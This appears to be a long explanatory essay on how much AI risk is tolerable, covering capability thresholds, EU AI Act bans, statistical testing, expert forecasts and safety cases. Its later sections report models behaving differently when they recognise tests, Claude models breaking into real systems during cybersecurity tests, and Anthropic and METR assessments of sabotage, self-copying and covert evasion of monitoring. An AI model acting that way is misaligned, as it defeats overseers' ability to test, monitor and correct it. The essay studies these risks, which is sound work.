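Developers' safety frameworks were assessed for paired thresholds. If a measure of danger passes one threshold, a measure of the safeguards must pass a matching one, and the developer must show why the remaining risk is then tolerable. For example, once a model can exploit most recent browser flaws, its safeguards might have to stop 999 in 1,000 attempts at misuse. Most frameworks specify the danger in some detail but commit the developer only to creating suitable safeguards.

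The scores measure companies' written policies rather than their practices, and scoring involves judgement. The researchers also used a standard that one of them had helped to write. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural for a young field, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The finding on risk tolerance is more robust than any company's exact score, because later versions of Anthropic's policy still set no maximum probability of harm.

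Developers can reply that they already know how to test abilities but not yet how to measure the probability of harm. They can test whether a model can break into a browser by letting it try, but the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack also depends on how many people attempt one, how skilled they are and how quickly defenders respond. OpenAI applies this reasoning in its framework by tracking only abilities that it can measure. Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds, but they also consider current risk estimates too unreliable to base release decisions on directly.

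This is a good reason to use capability thresholds, but not to leave the tolerable risk undefined. The SaferAI researchers argue that if a developer does not state the level of risk it accepts, outsiders can neither challenge that level nor notice when it rises. If 1,000 people a year tried to misuse a model for a serious attack, safeguards that stop 99% of them would let 10 through, and safeguards that stop 99.9% would let 1 through. The developer cannot determine which of the two is good enough by testing what the model can do.

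## Risks that should not be traded against benefits

Everyone who applies a capability threshold, a numerical limit or ALARP accepts that some harm will remain and tries to decide how much is tolerable. Supporters of the fifth view think that some risks are intolerable however large the benefits. They have three main reasons: the harm may violate someone's rights, the people at risk may never have agreed to it, or the harm may be catastrophic and impossible to undo.

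### Wrongs that other people's gains do not cancel

Suppose an employer is choosing between two CV sorters, and each would assess 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women.

| Sorter | Qualified men rejected | Qualified women rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| B | 30 | 60 | 90 |

An employer that counts only mistakes would choose B, but B makes a qualified woman twice as likely as a qualified man to lose her chance of the job. If one of the 60 women complains, the employer can't answer her by pointing out that more men got interviews, because that is what she is complaining about. On a rights-based view, discrimination wrongs the person who suffers it, and someone else's gain does not make up for that. On the same view, a company that secretly reads an employee's private messages wrongs that employee, even if it catches a few thieves.

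The EU AI Act applies the idea of acceptable risk to violations of rights as well as to injuries. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) found in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the Commission's 2021 draft equated trustworthy AI with AI whose risks are acceptable. They object that acceptability is a moral judgement, which the draft left mostly to developers. Developers know more about the technology than the public does, but this gives them no special authority to decide how much discrimination is acceptable.

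Laux and colleagues also cite an EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines, which describe human dignity as "absolute" and exclude it from balancing. If no trade-off is ethically acceptable, the developer should not go ahead with the system in that form. But Laux and colleagues do not argue for more bans. They consider the Act's sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable risks unfounded, and think developers and institutions have to earn trust through continuing checks.

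Balancing risks against benefits also has a practical problem. People who gain from a risky activity can often compensate those who lose, as when a driver's insurer pays for a damaged fence, but this works only if the victims know what happened. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting their rights, and that nobody may be able to explain an opaque system's results. The committee heard about AI that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and about profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. A worker is unlikely to claim compensation if she doesn't know that software flagged her.

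Providers of high-risk systems must still judge the residual risk to rights acceptable under Article 9, and they have little guidance on how to do this. In *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on an EU-funded standards forum, Prinzie notes that there are many methods for setting acceptable risks to health and safety but a lack of methods for rights. Her example is an AI system that wrongly refuses a student a place on a course, which may infringe the right to education. She thinks benefits typically cannot compensate for such an infringement. The only reply to the post recommended combining technical, legal and ethical perspectives and consulting the people affected, but named no established method.

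A forum post is weak evidence by itself, but Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, similarly calls the design of models for assessing these risks the Act's "elephant in the room". Without a method, a provider who declares a risk to rights acceptable has no agreed standard to justify the decision, though this doesn't prove that all such risks are unacceptable.

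### Who may put whom at risk

A mountaineer who climbs a dangerous peak chooses the risk, bears it and enjoys the climb. With most risks from AI, the people who decide, bear the risk and benefit are not all the same. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) describes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's method for examining such cases. It first identifies who is exposed to the risk, who benefits and who decides, then looks for ethically problematic combinations of these roles. The table applies these roles to some earlier examples.

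| Person | Exposed | Benefits | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountaineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warehouse worker | Yes | Through wages | Rarely |
| Owner of the warehouse company | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pedestrian near a driverless taxi | Yes | Perhaps, through safer roads | No |
| Person who never uses AI, if a model helps terrorists | Yes | Perhaps indirectly | No |

A calculation of total costs and benefits gives the same result regardless of who bears the risks and who receives the benefits. In *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), Hansson calls it a myth that decisions should weigh total risks against total benefits. He starts instead from each person's *prima facie* right not to be exposed to risk, which holds unless there is a good enough reason to override it.

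If people had an absolute right not to be put at risk by others, nobody could drive, because every journey puts pedestrians at some risk. A better version allows people to override the right when the risk is part of a fair system that also works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but each of them can also drive to work or call an ambulance. Someone who lives beside a factory and breathes its fumes without benefiting from it has a much stronger complaint, even if the factory's total benefits are enormous.

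Suppose a new AI model adds 1 in 1,000,000 to everyone's yearly risk of death, because it could help terrorists. It also lowers the risk by 10 in 1,000,000, through better medicine, for the nine-tenths of the world's 8 billion people whose hospitals can use it. The model then saves 72,000 lives a year and causes 8,000 deaths. Most people are better off, but the other 800 million bear the added risk and get nothing in return. On average, about 800 of them die each year as a result.

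Banning the model to protect this group would cause a net loss of 64,000 lives a year, which is hard to defend. The developer could instead make the model available to the remaining hospitals, so that everyone gains. The fairness objection is therefore often a better argument for sharing the benefits than for a ban. A developer that looked only at the totals might not notice the unfairness.

Consent could make a risk fair, but no one can obtain it from each of 8 billion people. Consent can also be worth little when people have no real alternative, as when the only employer in a town runs a dangerous warehouse. Some philosophers therefore look for a fair procedure for deciding about risks, since giving everyone a veto would prevent almost all activity.

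### When the harm is permanent and the odds are unknown

Multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity can make an extreme harm look like a minimal risk if its probability is low enough, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026). The calculation also gives little guidance if nobody knows the probability. If the chance of a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people is somewhere between 1 in 1 billion and 1 in 1,000 per year, the expected number of deaths per year is between 8 and 8 million.

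Precaution means acting against a serious danger before its probability is known. In EU law, the *precautionary principle* helps justify preventive measures when the science is uncertain. The case for precaution is strongest when a mistake could not be undone, as with the release of a dangerous open-weight model. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible releases among ten critical gaps in the UK's AI safety framework.

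Irreversibility can justify delaying a release that passes a cost-benefit test. Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring a total benefit of 100 units, with a 1% chance of a catastrophe that does 2,000 units of harm. Waiting a year would reduce the benefit to 90 units.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Publish now | 100 − 0.01 × 2,000 = 80 |
| Wait, find out whether the model is dangerous, and publish only if it is safe | 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 |
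| Wait, find out nothing, and publish | 90 − 0.01 × 2,000 = 70 |

Publishing the model now is better than never publishing it, but waiting is better than either if a year of research would settle whether the model is dangerous. If the research would settle nothing, the delay wastes a year. People who call for a delay should therefore explain what they expect to learn from it.

This is still a form of balancing, and it requires an estimate of probability. Stronger versions of precaution would prohibit or delay a technology because nobody can give a credible estimate. Their supporters argue that a company has no right to risk everyone's future on a guess, an objection based on both catastrophe and consent.

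### Bans in force

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which contains the Act's top tier, prohibits nine practices. Most of them have conditions or exceptions.

| Prohibited practice | Main condition or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people by subliminal or deceptive techniques | Applies only if significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | Applies only if significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely |
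| Social scoring | Applies if the score leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | Applies only to predictions based solely on profiling or personality |
| Collecting facial images from the internet or CCTV for recognition databases | Applies only to untargeted collection |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses are allowed |
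| Inferring traits such as race or religion from biometric data | Some labelling of lawfully acquired data is allowed |
| Live biometric identification in public places by police | Some searches for victims, serious threats and suspects are allowed |
| Generating intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Consent matters only for images of adults |

The last ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. Most people would think the users' enjoyment should not count at all, though a balancing test might weigh it against the victim's distress. The ban also reflects the importance of consent, since the same image of an adult may be harmless if that person agreed to it.

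In the warehouse, the operator may not use AI to infer workers' moods in order to raise output, even if output would double. It may be allowed to infer them for safety, for example to detect panic in someone working near the vehicles. The exception depends on the kind of benefit, not its size, because lawmakers have already decided which purposes can justify the practice.

Gasiola and colleagues describe the Act's approach as "severity-first", meaning that lawmakers look first at how seriously a practice could interfere with rights, and only then, if at all, at how likely that interference is. For instance, the ban on live biometric identification does not depend on how often the system identifies the wrong person, because even a perfectly accurate system would let the police follow people through a city.

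### Proposed limits on powerful AI

Britain has no equivalent of Article 5. *UK risks being AI tech 'dumping ground' without regulation, lawmakers warned* (Hersey, 2025) reported that witnesses told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Britain could become an outlet for AI that other countries had banned. In September 2026 the committee called for a law that would ban some uses outright and require prior approval for others that pose a high risk to human rights. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), lists subliminal techniques and the inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data as possible targets for a ban, and proposes a public consultation on the details.

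The committee would also ban some systems because of what they can do. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, quotes the committee's recommendation against developing or providing very powerful AI that risks "widespread and very serious harm", including AI able to evade effective human control. This goes well beyond Article 5, which bans particular practices, because a company could break such a law by building a system it never used.

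The same month, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for internationally agreed "red lines", limits that nobody may cross. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also objected to a handful of men holding almost unlimited power over AI. That objection would apply even if those men had estimated the risks correctly.

Some companies that could lose business from limits also support them. In December 2026 Microsoft called for laws to restrict the release of dangerous AI capabilities. Goldman (2026), in *Microsoft calls for urgent action to legally restrict AI before a 'crisis'*, described this as the most urgent plea yet from a large technology company. Microsoft's own document, *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), supports legal limits on developing and using the most dangerous capabilities, but proposes only an evidence-based conversation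 about whether to put them "off-limits" altogether.

Microsoft is more definite about AI systems that do AI research. It wants governments to set safeguards and limits that become stricter as these systems become more capable and autonomous. People could still use AI to assist research they direct. The main concern is AI that builds a series of ever more capable successors without meaningful human oversight. For other dangerous capabilities, Microsoft wants legislation that lets governments start with measures such as testing and monitoring, then restrict access to computing power if necessary. These limits would depend on the size of the risk, so they are closer to capability thresholds than to the ban on nudification apps.

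### Rights law also weighs interests

Defenders of balancing can reply that courts routinely balance rights. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a law may limit most rights if the limit is necessary and proportionate. The police may search a home with a warrant, although this invades the owner's privacy. Courts also assign a monetary value to some violations. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully transferring his personal data to another country.

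Some interferences with a right can be acceptable. A CV sorter that rejects women more often than men might be lawful in the EU if the difference came from a neutral requirement that the job needed, such as a pilot's licence. It would be much harder to justify if it marked women down for being women.

But proportionality differs from adding up costs and benefits, because a court asks whether the aim is legitimate and whether a less intrusive measure would achieve it. If sorter A is less intrusive than sorter B and works nearly as well, the employer will struggle to show that B is necessary, however much B saves. Also, no benefit can justify violating the essence of a Charter right, and some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no exceptions.

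Even an absolute right leaves open how much risk of violating it is acceptable. A state may never torture a prisoner, but it may run prisons even though there is always some chance that a guard will commit torture. Gasiola and colleagues argue that harm to the core of a right always outweighs a system's purpose, yet they accept that a very low probability of such harm may justify strict requirements instead of a ban. The rights-based view is therefore most convincing about deliberate acts and less helpful on accidents, where someone still has to decide how much prevention is enough.

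### Precaution can be dangerous too

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle is self-defeating because every option carries risks. A regulator that must forbid anything that might cause serious harm must also forbid any ban that might cause serious harm. For example, an AI model that finds flaws in software can help criminals break into hospital computer systems, but it can also help hospitals fix the flaws first. A ban would prevent both uses of that model, and criminals might still find another.

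A possible catastrophe is not always enough reason to prohibit something. Anyone who proposes a ban should estimate what people would lose from it. A year's delay to a model that speeds up medical research could lead to many deaths, which would be as permanent as any the model might cause.

The reply is weaker against a ban on something with little value. Banning nudification apps prevents a great deal of distress, and it is hard to think of a serious danger the apps reduce. The reply is also weaker when one of the harms being compared is far worse than the other. Society can recover from a year without a new model but might not recover from an engineered pandemic. Sunstein himself supports special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

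Showing that an AI system would prevent some harm does not settle objections based on rights. Suppose a city could prevent a few more robberies by using cameras to identify everyone who walks down the street. Someone who objects to constant surveillance can accept that more robberies will happen with the cameras off and still think the city has no right to identify everyone.

### Where a ban begins

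Every ban needs a boundary, and drawing one can bring back the questions about probability and severity that the ban was supposed to avoid. For example, a ban on discrimination that allowed no difference between the numbers of men and women wrongly rejected would also prohibit fair systems. If a system gives every person the same 5% chance of being wrongly rejected, and assesses 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the two totals will differ by 10 or more about a third of the time by chance alone.

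Chance would produce a gap as large as sorter B's less than once in 500 times, but whether B is discriminatory still depends on which test is used. Under a rule of thumb from the 1978 US employment guidelines, a group's selection rate suggests discrimination if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. B accepts 94% of qualified women and 97% of qualified men, a ratio of 0.97, so it passes. B looks much worse on a test that compares error rates, because it rejects qualified women at twice the rate of qualified men (6% against 3%).

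Companies may choose the interpretation that suits them, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". Article 5 bans exploiting vulnerable people if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Suppose a chatbot that exploits lonely users causes such harm in 1 of every 10 million conversations. Its provider could say that harm is extremely unlikely in any one conversation, even though a chatbot with a billion conversations a year would cause this harm to about 100 people.

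Deciding what a ban covers is different from deciding how much harm is tolerable, because once a practice is banned, its benefits no longer count. Lawmakers can also define a ban's scope in advance, whereas under Article 9 each provider judges its own system. Some cases need hardly any measurement. For example, a company that advertises an app for undressing strangers in photos can't plausibly claim that its product is a borderline case. A general-purpose image generator whose safeguards users occasionally bypass to make such images is a harder case, because someone has to decide how well those safeguards must work.

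Bans on capabilities are the hardest to define. Whether a model can "evade effective human control" depends on its tools, the people watching it and how well they have tested it. Defenders and attackers may also need the same ability. A rule about conduct, such as requiring a named person's approval before an AI system starts training its successor, would be easier to enforce. Inspectors could check the approvals and the computer logs without agreeing on how capable the system was.

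## Can the risk be measured well enough?

Apart from some outright bans, all the approaches described so far need an estimate of risk. Even a capability threshold depends on a rough judgement of how much harm the capability could lead to.

Koessler and colleagues note that people can estimate the probability of a harm from historical data, models or expert judgement. A new AI system has no historical data, so its developer usually starts by testing it.

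### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the warehouse detector goes through *n* encounters with people and misses nobody. If its true miss rate is *p* and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean record is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A detector with a high miss rate could still be lucky. To rule that out with 95% confidence, the engineer looks for the miss rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

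(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. To support a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the detector needs 30,000 encounters without a miss. At 10,000 encounters a year, that would take three years of operation.

The test is also hard to pass. A detector that misses 1 person in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss, and one that is ten times better still fails about a quarter of the time. If the engineer decides in advance to allow one miss, the test requires about 47,000 encounters.

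Stricter requirements soon become impractical to confirm by direct observation. With the scanner fitted, the vehicle fails to stop in about 1 encounter in 1,000,000, and confirming that rate would take 300 years in one warehouse. Observing a hundred similar warehouses could reduce this to three years. Confirming the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane. Aircraft engineers instead calculate such figures from the measured failure rates of parts. This works because they know what the parts are and how they fail, but a trained neural network has no comparable list of parts.

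Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

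Waymo has since driven almost that far, because it put far more than 100 cars on the road. Its injury record became informative much sooner because injuries are more common than deaths.

### When the tests do not match real use

The rule of three works only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose 5% of real encounters happen in dusty air, but none of the 30,000 tests did. A detector could then pass every test and still miss everyone in dusty air, which is 1 person in 20 overall, and more tests in clean air would not reveal the problem.

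If the supplier updates the detector's software every month, each version encounters only about 830 people, enough to support a miss rate of about 1 in 280. The supplier can save time by running old camera recordings through the new version. This works well as long as nobody used the recordings to train it and workers still behave the same way around the vehicles.

Unlike the warehouse detector, a language model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only 300 of 30,000 tests then provide evidence about how it behaves outside tests, so passing all 30,000 supports a failure rate below 1 in 100 instead of below 1 in 10,000. The developer usually does not know what share of tests the model recognises, either. This *evaluation awareness* was the main point on which METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic's sabotage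 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, because it may weaken the tests of whether the model is aligned, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developer intended.

Tests of ability can also be too easy. To show that a model cannot do something dangerous, testers need tasks that it fails. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. The tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought it likely that Mythos 5 could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on trends in earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

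### Modelling the route to harm

Nobody can test how often criminals will use a model to rob a bank, but researchers can break the crime into steps, estimate each one and multiply the results, as Anterola and colleagues did for cybercrime.

Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) did this in more detail in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which models nine different attacks. They took the steps of each attack from a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. Human experts, and language models imitating experts, used AI systems' scores in hacking tests to estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to produce a range of results. In these results, AI made attacks faster and more effective and let attackers reach more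 targets, for reasons that differed between the models.

The weakness of this method is that errors multiply. Suppose a model has five factors, and each could be three times too high or three times too low. If the errors are independent, the result could be wrong in either direction by a factor of about:

3^√5 ≈ 12

With an estimate of 10 deaths a year, the true number could then be from about 1 to about 120. If all five errors went in the same direction, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of 243.

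Comparisons of risk are more reliable than absolute estimates, because many of the errors cancel out. A filter that stops half of all attempts halves the expected harm whether there are 20 attackers or 2,000. A developer can therefore use a risk model to choose between two safeguards even without knowing whether either is enough.

### Asking experts

Many of the numbers in such models come from expert judgement. Researchers often collect it using the *Delphi method*, in which experts give their estimates separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own.

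The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median answer was 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models and sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen all orders. Most of the experts did not expect AI to match such a team until after 2030, but further tests suggested that an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025.

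These numbers are rough, but they may be good enough for some decisions. The example limit given earlier allowed AI models to add 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Without safeguards, the experts' estimates imply an increase of 1.2 percentage points, or 120 times that limit. Even if they overestimated the increase tenfold, it would be well above the limit, so the government could require safeguards without a better estimate. With the safeguards, the estimated increase is 0.1 percentage points, still ten times the limit, but if that were a tenfold overestimate, the safeguards would be enough to meet the limit.

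Forecasters disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI by enough to change whether it would count as tolerable. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2023) reports a tournament in which specialists debated with "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Spread evenly over the period, these are about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000 a year. HSE's limit for a member of the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, is between the two. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. The percentages date from 2022 and are out of date, but nobody has found a way to settle which group was right.

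In other fields, analysts can give more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. An expert who correctly predicts how often pumps fail deserves more trust when estimating how often valves fail. Predicting next year's AI test scores well is much weaker evidence that someone can estimate the risk of extinction.

### Learning from rare failures

A model may be safe in 10,000 test conversations and still cause harm over a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict some of these failures. The researchers calculated how likely each question was to produce a harmful answer, rather than counting harmful answers, and then looked at how the highest probability in a sample rises as the sample grows.

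In a simplified example, a model gives no harmful answers in testing, but the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing one. The riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1 million chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10 million questions will have a 1 in 100 chance. Jones and colleagues could forecast several kinds of bad behaviour in this way for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. The forecasts assume that later questions come from the same mixture as the test questions, so they do not cover users who change their approach or dangers that nobody chose to look for.

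Developers can also search their records for past failures, but it is hard to turn the count into a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

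Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have gone online, and found three of the four cases. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan picked out, and found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

The first search suggests a rate of 1 in 47,000, and the second, wider search suggests a rate of 1 in 120 million. The second rate is more reassuring about what has happened so far, but Claude had little opportunity to attack anyone in most of the transcripts in that search. Neither rate predicts how often a model would break in if another company made the same configuration error, which is probably what that company would want to know.

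### When colours replace numbers

Organisations that lack precise estimates often use a *risk matrix*, a grid that assigns a colour to each combination of probability and severity. Here is a small one.

| Chance per year | 1 to 10 deaths | 10 to 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | Amber | Red |
| 0.1% to 1% | Green | Amber |

Suppose a faulty update has a 2% chance per year of killing 12 people, and a battery fire has a 9% chance per year of killing 9. The update is red on the matrix and the fire is amber, so the company deals with the update first. But the expected number of deaths per year is 0.24 from the update and 0.81 from the fire, so the matrix ranks the smaller risk higher even though every entry in it is correct.

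This happens because the bands are wide. Within a single cell, the expected number of deaths can vary by a factor of 100. Narrower bands make such mistakes smaller and rarer, but they require better estimates, and a company that had those could multiply likelihood by severity instead of using a matrix. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can do worse than choosing at random when the more likely harms tend to be less severe, as is the case for many risks.

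A company might still prefer to rate the update red because it considers accidents that kill many people at once especially bad. It should then choose how much extra weight to give them, rather than leave that to where the matrix's cell boundaries fall. Matrices are most useful for a first sorting of a long list of risks in which the worst are thousands of times greater than the mildest.

### Arguing that a system is safe enough

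A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It combines different kinds of evidence, including some that can't be quantified. In the warehouse, the main claim might be that each worker's risk of death is below 1 in 1,000,000 a year. That claim would depend on smaller claims about the detector's miss rate, the scanner's failure rate and how often both fail together. Setting these out separately lets a critic challenge a specific one, such as how often both fail together.

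*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the safety arguments available to AI developers into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent it from causing one, or that it would behave well even if it could cause one. The fourth argument, meant for later systems, relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved trustworthy.

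A safety case can miss serious hazards when its writers already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the case as paperwork and missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

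### METR's review of Anthropic's claim

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 contains one of the most detailed arguments of this kind for general-purpose models. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model. The section on misalignment covers the risk that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by sabotaging safety research, copying itself to outside computers or misleading a government. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low", up from "very low" in February.

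Anthropic splits the risk by type of misalignment and asks how much harm each type could do and whether safeguards would prevent it.

| Type of misalignment | How likely or harmful | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present everywhere | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and present only in some contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely |

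Two further claims are that Anthropic has considered enough routes to harm and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, the ability to evade the oversight Anthropic relies on. If they lack this ability, then seeing no serious sabotage is good evidence that there is none. Suppose a model initially had a 10% chance of having a serious hidden flaw. If monitoring would catch such a flaw nine times in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If monitoring would catch it only one time in five, the chance is still about 8%.

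In October, three METR researchers examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. In the terms of Clymer and colleagues, they accepted the argument from inability but were much less convinced by the other two.

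Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic concedes some of this. It acknowledges that covert capabilities may be stronger and evaluation awareness more common than it believes, and that relevant abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as models grow.

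Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its comments did not change any of the reviewers' conclusions.

It is consistent to think that a risk is probably low and that the evidence for this is inadequate, but the difference matters for deciding whether the risk is tolerable. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, and thinks there is a 5% chance that it is really 1 in 100. The average is:

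0.95 × 1/100,000 + 0.05 × 1/100 ≈ 1 in 2,000

That is about 50 times the reviewer's best guess. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that that guess is wrong, so better evidence could be worth more here than another safeguard against dangers Anthropic already knows about.

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities also gets weaker with each more capable model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Anthropic's February 2026 report then claimed that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

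By the summer, the dispute over automated research had narrowed to small differences. Anthropic's threshold included a doubling in the pace of progress, and its public report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so an estimate with its range is more informative than a yes-or-no answer about whether the pace has doubled.

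Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but uncertainty remained. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

### Which risks can be estimated now

Ziosi and colleagues divide the unsolved problems of managing these risks into three types: those with no scientific or technical consensus, those where AI developers' practices conflict with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but haven't done it. More research is the obvious answer only to the first type. For example, a company that doesn't write down how it expects people to misuse its model needs to do that work, which doesn't depend on new research.

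Estimating the risk that people lose control of AI belongs mainly to the first type. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an increasingly powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks most companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence about specific questions than check those claims.

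The computing power used to train a model is easy for its developer to measure but not very informative about risk. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues consider computing power a very imperfect indicator of risk and suggest using it only to decide which models need closer examination.

For particular harms, the quality of the estimate depends mostly on how often the harm happens and whether anyone would notice it.

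| Harm | Best available evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes of driverless taxis | Hundreds of recorded crashes | A fairly precise rate |
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected by a CV sorter | A check of a sample of decisions | A fairly precise rate, if the checkers can tell who was qualified |
| People missed by a warehouse detector | Tests in known conditions | A rate down to about 1 in 10,000, but not for new conditions |
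| Cybercrime with the help of AI | Risk models and partial records | A rough total, and better comparisons between safeguards |
| A biological attack with the help of AI | Expert judgement and laboratory tests | A decision only if the estimate is far from the limit |
| A model that deliberately undermines human control | Tests of ability and arguments about safeguards | No reliable probability |

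Measuring the risk in the second row takes little data, and an employer that says it cannot do so has usually not tried. If a sorter wrongly rejects 50 applicants in a random sample of 1,000 qualified ones, its true error rate is probably between 3.7% and 6.5%.

Even for the last row, a developer can measure some parts of the risk. It can instruct a model to attempt sabotage and count how many attempts its monitors catch. If they catch all of 300 attempts, the rule of three puts the miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. That figure applies only to the kinds of sabotage the testers thought of, attempted by a model following their instructions. A model acting on its own might choose a method that the monitors are worse at spotting, and the test doesn't measure how likely a model is to attempt sabotage.

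## Who decides, and whose view of the risk counts?

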